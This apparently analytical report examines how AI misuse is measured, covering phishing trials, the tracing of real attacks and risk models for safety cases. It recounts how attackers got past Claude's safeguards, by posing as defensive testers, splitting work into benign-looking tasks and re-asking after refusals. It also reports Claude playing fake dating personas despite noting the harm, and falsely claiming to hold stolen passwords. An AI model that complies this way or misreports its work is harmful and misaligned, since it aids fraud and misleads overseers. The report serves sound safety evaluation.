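The most closely related studies from 2026 don't repeat the test on older people. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) compares AI-written phishing messages with four levels of detail about the recipient's workplace. Its participants knew the messages were simulated and said what they would do with them, so the results measure intended clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) does compare AI-written emails with real phishing emails, which separate groups rated with harmless emails mixed in, but it measures how suspicious the emails seemed, not whether anyone clicked.

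These designs are cheaper and raise fewer ethical problems than sending people fake scams. But people who are asked to judge an email look at it more carefully than they would on a busy morning. The physician who clicked on a discount he didn't need might well have rated the same email as suspicious if he had been asked to judge it.

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) moves from emails to phone scams, which used to require a human caller. Calls could matter more than emails for older people, but testing them wouldn't provide the missing comparison for emails.

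### Why the UK fraud study need not conflict

The UK AI Security Institute's finding that text models give fraudsters limited practical help is compatible with 12 people clicking on AI-written scams. The Institute graded answers across every stage of a fraud, from planning to evading detection, and an email is only one part of one stage.

The Institute also averaged over all answers, while Reuters used only the best. According to *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, 5.6% of answers provided material that was at least ready to use. At that rate, a scammer who collected 100 answers would have five or six usable ones and could send the best to thousands of people.

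Nor does the 11% measure uplift. The clicks were real, but the Institute's conclusion could still be right.

### Consent when a test depends on deception

A phishing test doesn't work if the participants know what to look for. In the 2023 and 2024 trials, the researchers told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and did not mention that they would track clicks. A university ethics board approved both trials, and the researchers explained everything to the participants afterwards.

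The deception in the study of older people was milder, since the volunteers knew it was about how they behaved with emails. Harvard's ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers took no money or banking information. Several participants said they appreciated what they had learned.

Still, volunteers who agree to a study on emails have not quite agreed to be tricked, and someone who falls for a fake scam may feel ashamed. An immediate explanation limits that harm, and without such tests researchers would learn about these scams only from real victims. The deception seems reasonable when it leads only to a click on a harmless link, but it would be much harder to defend if it let people believe they had lost their savings.

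Heiding and Lermen mention giving an explanation only to the people who clicked. The other 96 volunteers should get one too, since some may have spotted a scam and worried about it. It would also be useful to ask them why they didn't click, as the researchers did in both earlier trials.

### A trial that would close the gaps

A better trial would start with a whole-system test in which the red team logs every request, refusal and ban. The researchers would then send volunteers a random sample of the emails the team obtained and separately test the ones the team thought best. This would connect the bypass rate to the click rate and show how much a criminal gains by choosing which emails to send.

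The researchers would randomly assign volunteers to receive these emails, ones that skilled people had written without AI, or ordinary scam emails. A fourth group would receive harmless offers, to measure how many people click on anything. Each group would need dozens of different texts, so that one unusually effective email couldn't determine the result. To keep effort equal, the human writers could have the same number of hours as the red team.

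All emails would pass through the volunteers' normal spam filters. The researchers could send copies to test accounts at the same email providers to estimate how many reached an inbox.

Such a trial would need far more people. If each person received one email, it would need about 480 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 4.5% to 9%, and about 3,500 per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 6%.

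Tests of that size are possible. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a two-week experiment at a South African institution that covered all 25,579 of its email users, without relying on volunteers. An institution can authorise tests on its own email system, but nobody can authorise them on behalf of older people at home. Researchers could instead ask older people to agree to occasional simulated scams over the next year. Most would probably stop watching for them after a few months, which would reduce the extra caution that Heiding and Lermen worried about.

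To measure something closer to a real loss, the link could lead to a form that asks for personal details. The form would record only that someone tried to submit it, discard what they typed, and immediately explain the study. Estimating how often a stolen card number leads to lost money would still require banks' records of real fraud.

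## Tracing real attacks back through the safeguards

Investigators can start from an attack that has already happened and reconstruct which safeguards it met, which of them failed, what the model contributed and what damage followed. This also covers the action link, since a real criminal chose to act. Tests that follow a prompt towards harm leave that link out.

Backward tracing can't produce a bypass rate. An investigator who starts from victims finds only attacks that got through, so every safeguard in the sample seems to have failed. Attempts that a safeguard stopped have no victims and appear only in the company's logs.

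### The records and who holds them

The investigator first identifies the accounts behind the attack, then puts their exchanges with the model in order and notes how each safeguard responded. The investigator then matches the model's answers to evidence from the victim, such as an email or a malicious program, and estimates how much of the damage would have happened without the model. No single organisation holds all the records needed for this.

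| Record | What it can show | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and classifier decisions | Which safeguards acted and what the model supplied | The AI company, or a business that resells its model |
| Registration details, payments and network addresses | Which accounts belong together | The AI company |
| Messages and fake profiles | Whether the material reached anyone | Messaging and social media companies |
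| Server logs, malicious programs and copied files | Whether a break-in worked | The victim and any security firm it hires |
| Complaints and bank transfers | How much money people lost | Victims, banks and the police |
| Offenders' documents and testimony | How they used the answers | The police, and sometimes journalists |

A single detail, such as an email address, can connect an AI company's records to a security company's. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

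Sometimes an attack can't be traced back to the requests behind it because the service kept no copy of what its users asked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that used such a service to hide its customers' requests.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands and other software, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic's account can be compared with each safeguard in turn.

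| Safeguard | What happened, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Access controls | The group had several accounts. Anthropic does not explain how it got them. |
| Trained refusal | The operators posed as a security firm doing defensive testing and split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. |
| Classifiers | Anthropic improved them afterwards, but does not say whether they flagged anything at the time. |
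| Account monitoring | The sustained activity led to detection in mid-September 2025. |
| Bans | Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation. |

Monitoring detected the campaign only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group went unnoticed.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and, at Anthropic's rough count, made four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

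If people do only 10–20% of the work, and their time limits the group, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets. Claude's mistakes would reduce that gain. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. If checking added 10% of the original workload, a tenfold gain would fall to fivefold.

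The share of the work a model did also doesn't measure its uplift. The group mostly used freely available tools for testing network security, and a well-funded state group could presumably have hired more people to run them. The model probably helped this group mainly by adding speed and scale. Anthropic argues that less experienced groups could now run similar campaigns. That may be true, but this case can't show it because the attackers were professionals.

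The model's false claims also make attacks harder to trace. If Claude reports in a log that it stole a password, that doesn't prove it did, so an investigator needs confirmation from the victim's systems. Anthropic says it validated "a handful" of intrusions among roughly 30 targets, but doesn't explain how. If a handful means three to six, the group broke into 10–20% of its targets. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic does not name them or estimate what the thefts cost. It also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams. If it did, closing the accounts would not have ended the intrusions.

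Outside security researchers doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. They also complained that the company had published no technical traces, such as network addresses or malicious files, that others could look for in their own systems. The second complaint seems fair, because nobody else can check the account without such traces.

The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret, since Anthropic doesn't say whether it refers to actions, hours or something else. Measured in hours, the example above would put the human share between about 1% and 14%. Anthropic's summary also overstated the attack's speed at first. The next day, the company corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. These problems don't suggest that the campaign didn't happen. The story is partly embarrassing for Anthropic, though the company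 also uses it to argue that defenders need Claude.

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives outsiders more information by listing network addresses and domains for several cases. One of these cases was a Russian espionage campaign that reached its targets partly through hotel Wi-Fi and used a method Microsoft had also described in July.

### Accounts from scam compounds

Testimony can show what happened after a chatbot gave an answer. Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old who lives in Kenya, told Reuters that recruiters had promised him a customer service job in Thailand. Instead, he spent four months in KK Park, a compound on the Myanmar–Thai border where bosses force people to run online scams. In Reuters' *ChatGPT was used 'to help scammers do their thing'* (2025), he says he used ChatGPT to improvise new approaches, some of which made earlier victims lose more money. Two Burmese men told Reuters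 that they had used ChatGPT in other compounds.

Okindo also said the bosses beat workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons. A worker in that position will probably not give up after one refusal, so a threat model based on a casual scammer would underestimate how many times they would try.

His account connects ChatGPT to real losses, which the phishing study could not do. But without his prompts, nobody can tell whether the model ever refused, or whether the victims would have paid anyway.

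Many scammers may never open an account with an AI company. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by the nonprofit C4ADS, draws on its investigation with the Associated Press into scam compounds' use of software that obscure companies had built on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. C4ADS interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and analysed the software's source code. One product translates more than 100 languages, and another manages conversations on 15 platforms, writes automatic replies and passes victims from one scammer to the next. The AI company's direct customer is then the software company, whose computers may hold the only record of which scammer sent which message.

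Police or reporters who enter a scam compound can find records of the business. Reuters' *Abandoned Cambodian scam hub exposes brutality, banality of fraud* (2026) describes financial statements showing that the managers charged tenants several thousand dollars a month in rent. The US government estimates that Americans lost $10 billion to scam centres in Southeast Asia in 2024, according to Reuters. Neither figure shows how much people lost because of an AI model.

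OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers the same industry from the company's side. After a tip from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned a network of accounts whose users, probably based in or near the Cambodian town of Poipet, ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. The scammers' conversations suggest that they may have contacted hundreds of people and that some victims lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify those losses and does not know the total.

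### What the companies' reports count

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company has disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That figure measures the company's enforcement, and it could rise because misuse increased or because detection improved. Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret, because one scam centre can open thousands of accounts. For example, Fortune (2025) reports that in six months Meta banned over 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres.

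A ban may also achieve little. Anthropic closed the accounts of the platform that hid its customers' requests, and the operator was back within days. Some of those customers did potentially dangerous virus research, and the platform sent any requests that Claude's safeguards blocked to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic's logs would record a successful block, even though the user may have got the answer from the other model.

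The September report contains some of the best public evidence on how safeguards behave against real attackers. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was building surveillance software, but the safeguards worked less well when the group spread the work over smaller sessions. In a Chinese police case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing dissent, then complied when the user asked again. Anthropic selected these cases, so the results don't give a general refusal rate.

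The clearest failure involved a network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real users, who had to buy credits to keep chatting. It sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user. The instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in a single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which it had noted the harm in its reasoning. Anthropic gives no figure for the money users lost.

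Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable and most heavily protected models. That is encouraging, but the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the public had access to Fable for only about two of those months. Attackers can also choose a less protected model. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

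For influence operations, companies often use the Breakout Scale, which has six levels and rates how far material spreads, but doesn't measure whether it changes anyone's mind. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that seems to have reached few people. OpenAI rated another Russian campaign at level five, the first time it had given that rating, because politicians in several countries had probably commented on the material. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI could not corroborate everything the operators claimed in their internal reports. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. An attacker's account of success can therefore be as unreliable as the model's.

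Google also published a threat tracker in 2026, which Anthropic cites as a source on attempts to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This kind of abuse involves no scam victim or break-in to trace.

### Missing links and a biased sample

AI companies have the prompts but rarely learn the outcome. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live. Police have the opposite problem, because a victim can show them a message but usually can't tell who or what wrote it. According to The Record, an INTERPOL study based on a survey of 36 member states found that more than half of cybercrime in Africa now uses AI in some way. Police don't have the attackers' prompts, so this figure depends heavily on what they believe about the cases they see.

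Attackers also divide their work between models. The dating network used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest replies for its human workers and a third for images. Each company would see only the part of the operation that used its own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that some attackers use several models at different stages.

Logs can point to the wrong person. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign using stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account, so the attacks appeared under the names of the keys' owners. The activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets.

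AI companies have no logs of attacks that use models running on the attackers' own computers. A consultant used Claude to help build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models. Banning the consultant interrupted the development work but left the system running.

The cases that companies detect are unlikely to be typical. Suppose there are 900 clumsy campaigns, of which 2% succeed and companies detect half, and 100 skilled ones, of which 40% succeed and companies detect 5%. If detection doesn't depend on success within each group, about 5.8% of all campaigns succeed but only about 2.4% of the detected ones do. Someone who studied only detected cases would underestimate the success rate by more than half.

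Publication can also bias the sample the other way. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse, so a reader who took them as typical would overestimate the average attacker's capability. Because the sizes of both biases are unknown, the share of published attacks that succeeded can't stand in for $P(S\mid B,U,A)$.

### Joining the records

Companies already exchange some information case by case. WhatsApp's tip led OpenAI to the Cambodian network, and Anthropic shared details of the dating apps with other AI companies and with Apple and Google. These exchanges help companies find and close accounts. Estimating harm would also require others to report back to AI companies, for example a bank that knows how much money a particular scam took.

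Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes requiring developers to disclose incidents on an ongoing basis, which could make the developer's half of the record more complete. To link it to the half held by police and banks, all three would need to use the same identifiers for a case, such as email addresses or payment accounts. They could compare these identifiers in scrambled form, so that nobody had to hand over the conversations of people who turned out to be innocent.

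Joined records would also help estimate how many attackers nobody has found. If an AI company lists $n_1$ criminal groups, the police independently list $n_2$, and $m$ groups appear on both lists, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

If, to take invented numbers, one list had 200 groups, the other had 150, and 30 groups were on both, the estimated total would be 1,000 groups, with 680 on neither list. If the two organisations shared tips, the overlap would grow and the estimate would be too low. The estimate would also miss groups that use only local models, since they could never appear on the company's list.

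To measure uplift, investigators would still need a comparison, such as between the earnings of scam compounds that use AI and those that don't. But the best-organised compounds may have adopted AI first, and they would probably have earned more than the others even without it.

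## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the release would add. It can estimate this from test results, such as the hours a red team took to find a jailbreak or the click rate in a phishing study, only if it also estimates how many attackers there are, how long they keep trying and how much damage each success does. A safety case combines the test results and these estimates in one argument, with evidence for each step.

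Clymer and colleagues wrote an example for a hypothetical developer, arguing that its assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The developer has to choose that threshold. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), laws in California and New York offer a reference point, because they require companies to reduce risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

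### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer's experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the misuse they fear. If these requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the experts can substitute safer ones, but the developer then has to show that it trained its safeguards as thoroughly on the substitutes as on the real requests.

A red team then tries to get the model to answer the requests. It consists of contractors, hired for their skill at evading safeguards, and members of the public who compete for rewards. The contractors earn a bonus for succeeding and own no shares in the developer, since shareholders might prefer the model to pass. They can use anything a novice could get, including jailbreaks sold on black markets.

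A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The scores produce a curve for each tester showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer adds time for the accounts each tester would have lost, then combines the curves.

The uplift model converts this time into expected harm. For any version of the world, the yearly risk is

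$$R = a \times D \times \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the average damage from a successful one. $f(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance that an attacker who spends time $t$ succeeds. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across attackers. The uplift is $R$ with the safeguarded assistant minus $R$ without any assistant.

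In this model, safeguards work by costing the attacker time:

$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}(t+E) = p_{\text{unprotected}}(t)$$

$E$ is the extra time it takes to get the same requests past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker would need 20 days to make 60 requests to an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards for them takes another 30 days. He then needs 50 days to reach the chance of success he would otherwise have had after 20, and he never reaches it if he gives up sooner.

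Taken literally, this equation can overstate how much safeguards reduce risk. If evading them takes long enough, the attacker's calculated chance of success falls below what it would be without an AI assistant, because the calculation is done as if he keeps struggling with the assistant. A real attacker would go back to a search engine, so a developer should not count any reduction below the no-assistant level.

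The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated uplift is below the threshold. The red team keeps working after the release, and the developer forecasts the risk one month ahead. If the forecast approaches the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

### Which parts rest on tests

| Input | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team test |
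| Time lost to account bans | A separate red-team test, plus experts' allowance for illegal methods that testers can't use |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | Experts' estimate, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Number of requests an attacker makes per day | Experts' estimate, using the same tests |
| Chance of success without the model | Experts' estimate |
| Attempts per year | Experts' estimate |
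| Time attackers are willing to spend | Experts' estimate |
| Damage per success | Experts' estimate |

Only the first two inputs come from testing the safeguards. The model also makes six assumptions:

1. An attacker needs at least two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
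4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model.
6. Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. They support this with expert assessment, not a test. They also rely on experts for the claims that the requests represent real misuse and that the assistant could push risk above the threshold only by helping novices in this one way.

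The fourth assumption seems particularly doubtful. A capable assistant might attract people who would never have tried without it, or make a successful attack more damaging, but the model holds the number of attempts and the damage per successful attack fixed. A developer could raise both estimates to allow for this, but would need some idea of how much.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, an attacker either persists until he has beaten the safeguards and then gets the model's full help, or gives up on the model and carries on without it. The uplift is then

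$$\text{uplift} = N \times s \times (p_1-p_0) \times D$$

$N$ is the number of attackers per year, $s$ the share who persist, $p_1$ and $p_0$ the chances of success with and without the model, and $D$ the harm per success.

Suppose 200 people a year attempt a certain crime. Each has a 1% chance of success without the model and 5% with it, and each success does $40 million of harm. The red team finds that beating the safeguards takes 8 weeks. Experts estimate that half of the remaining attackers give up every 2 weeks, so one in sixteen keeps trying for the full 8 weeks.

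Without the model, attackers would succeed twice a year and cause $80 million of harm. An unprotected model would raise that to ten successes and $400 million, an uplift of $320 million. With the safeguards, 12.5 attackers a year would get the model's help, which would add half a success and $20 million of harm. If the threshold for added harm were $30 million a year, the developer could release the model.

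The next table shows what happens to the $20 million when one input is half or double its original value.

| Input | Original value | Uplift if halved | Uplift if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 200 | $10 million | $40 million |
| Harm per success | $40 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Chance of success without the model | 1% | $22.5 million | $15 million |
| Chance of success with the model | 5% | $7.5 million | $45 million |
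| Time needed to beat the safeguards | 8 weeks | $80 million | $1.25 million |
| Time in which half the attackers give up | 2 weeks | $1.25 million | $80 million |

The share of attackers who persist affects the risk estimate most, because it falls exponentially as the safeguards take longer to beat. That share depends equally on the time needed to beat the safeguards, which the red team measures, and on attackers' patience, which experts have to guess. If the guess is off by a factor of two, the risk estimate could be too low by a factor of four, even if the red team's measurement is perfect.

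The result also depends on attackers giving up at a steady rate. If 5% of them never gave up, the uplift could not fall below $16 million, no matter how long the safeguards took to beat. Some attackers, such as workers held in scam compounds, may well never give up.

### Models that split an attack into stages

Murray and colleagues start from the attack instead of the safeguards. They model nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, using a six-step method that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes in general terms. They break each attack into stages, such as getting into a network, moving between its computers and copying data, and multiply the stages' conditional probabilities of success.

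One of the nine is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals copy and encrypt a company's files and demand payment. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without real help from AI, 10 gangs would each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks would succeed, and each success would cost the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives a total loss of about $102 million a year.

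They checked this figure against what is known about the criminals' income. At these rates, each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year in ransoms before costs, which seems plausible. If members of every ransomware group brought in the same amount, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million. The actual total for 2024 was $813 million, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

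To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test problem, such as exploiting a real software flaw. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed and revised their answers.

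This takes weeks or months, so the human experts covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values.

With the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely value for ransomware against small companies was about $103 million a year, almost the same as the simple estimate without AI. But the 5th to 95th percentile range was $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, and the long upper tail pulls the average well above the most likely value. The human experts expected much larger increases in risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

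Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable model, which makes little sense when that model can do everything the weaker one can. The human experts gave some odd estimates too, including one that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI.

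Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results are more useful for comparing scenarios, although the disagreement between human and simulated experts makes even that uncertain.

### Adding safeguards to the staged models

The staged models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, so they leave safeguards out. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the models' estimates by the chance that an attacker gets that access. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study from the same project, separates the chance that attackers get access from the chance that they succeed once they have it.

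The two approaches could therefore be combined, using the safety case's red team to estimate the chance of access and the staged model to estimate the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. If safeguards kept 90% of ransomware gangs from using a model, about 10% of the uplift it gives them would remain. Less would remain if the gangs could use an open-weight model instead.

Anterola and colleagues try something similar for cybercrime as a whole. They start from an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, plausibly between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They then add the effect of a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, guided by its results on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. A multiplier represents how widely attackers can use the model, and it equals 1 when the public has access through an API.

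Anterola and colleagues calculate that a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies about $67 billion a year in added harm with public access. They chose the multipliers and many of the other values themselves, and they describe the figures as illustrative. Their $1 billion threshold is a yearly total across many attacks, while the $1 billion in the California law refers to damage from a single incident, so exceeding their threshold would not necessarily meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

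The staged models also mostly leave out defences outside the AI company, and they don't predict how victims will respond to better attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sketches a way to include such defences for phishing. Its diagram links the quality of an AI-written email and the strength of the recipient's email filter to the chance that an employee opens the message. The diagram is only an illustration, and researchers would still have to estimate the probabilities and test the result.

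### Objections to these estimates

Because disasters are rare, there is almost no data to check an estimate against. Suppose a developer calculates that its model will contribute to one catastrophe every 50 years on average. If that is right, there is an 82% chance that the first 10 years will pass without one. If the true rate is five times higher, the chance is still 37%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the developer was right.

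Breaking an attack into stages helps estimate its risk because some stages happen often enough to measure. Murray and colleagues could compare their ransomware model with real ransom payments. But there is no such data for attacks that have never happened, and Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too limited to support a numerical estimate. For those risks, the calculation is mainly useful for showing which measurements are missing.

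An expected value can also hide the risk of rare, severe disasters. A 1% yearly chance of $10 billion in damage has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $100 million a year, but few governments would treat them alike. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method may handle extreme losses badly, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to use the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

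Another objection is that real attackers may be better than the red team. Clymer and colleagues reply that their threat model covers novices, and that the red team's contractors are more skilled than novices and have at least the same resources. The rules also favour the contractors, who can choose the easiest requests first and submit wrong answers without penalty, whereas a novice who acted on a wrong answer could lose weeks.

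That reply works for the average novice. But the safety case requires only that testers be more competent *on average*, and a few unusually talented attackers could account for most of the successes. Keeping the public competition open after release would help, since it would attract some of the same talent. It wouldn't help with skilled criminals or states, which the example leaves out by assuming that the model could add serious risk only through novices.

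A new public jailbreak could suddenly make the estimate obsolete. In the worked example, the time needed to beat the safeguards would drop from 8 weeks to almost nothing, and the uplift would rise from $20 million to $320 million a year. If the developer restored the safeguards after a month, the extra harm would be about $25 million. This assumes that attackers could use the model's help only during that month, but in reality they could save its answers for later.

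Clymer and colleagues simulate this case. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak removes all protection. In their example, the risk then takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still need time to do the rest of the work. A developer that can respond within a month would have about two months to notice the jailbreak.

The simulation assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt the crime or when. That seems optimistic, because publicity could bring in new attackers at once. The three months also depend on the harm being slow to carry out. Someone can get a phishing email and send it the same afternoon, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach probably wouldn't work for threats that emerge faster than a developer can respond. Continuous monitoring therefore works well against harms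 that require long, difficult projects, but poorly against most fraud.

Cautious assumptions can greatly overstate risk. If the developer in the worked example doubled its estimates of the number of attackers, the harm per success and attackers' patience to be safe, the calculated uplift would rise from $20 million to $320 million, as much as the original estimate for a model with no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

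Finally, a number can look more certain than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that simplified risk scores may close off discussion too early, but Murray and colleagues argue that exact numbers let experts see where they disagree. Either can be right, depending on whether the publisher includes the range and the assumptions. A developer that reported only "$103 million" for the ransomware scenario would leave out nearly everything the exercise found.

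Anterola and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a trigger that doesn't depend on their dollar figures. Under their proposal, a developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. They intended this to rule out a single lucky run, but with the type of interval they chose, one success always meets the condition. They would need to set the threshold above zero or require a minimum number of successes.

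### Whether developers publish such estimates

Complete estimates of this kind are probably uncommon, and it is unclear whether any developer has published one for a model it deployed in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) finds little research that gives risk measures or estimates for the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that risk assessments draw mainly on model evaluations, incident monitoring and expert judgement.

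Most companies' own rules set a capability threshold, such as the ability to automate an attack from start to finish, and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses it. A company can follow such a rule without estimating how many attackers there are or how much harm the safeguards prevent. Or it may have made an estimate and kept it private, perhaps because the details would help attackers or because the number would be hard to defend.
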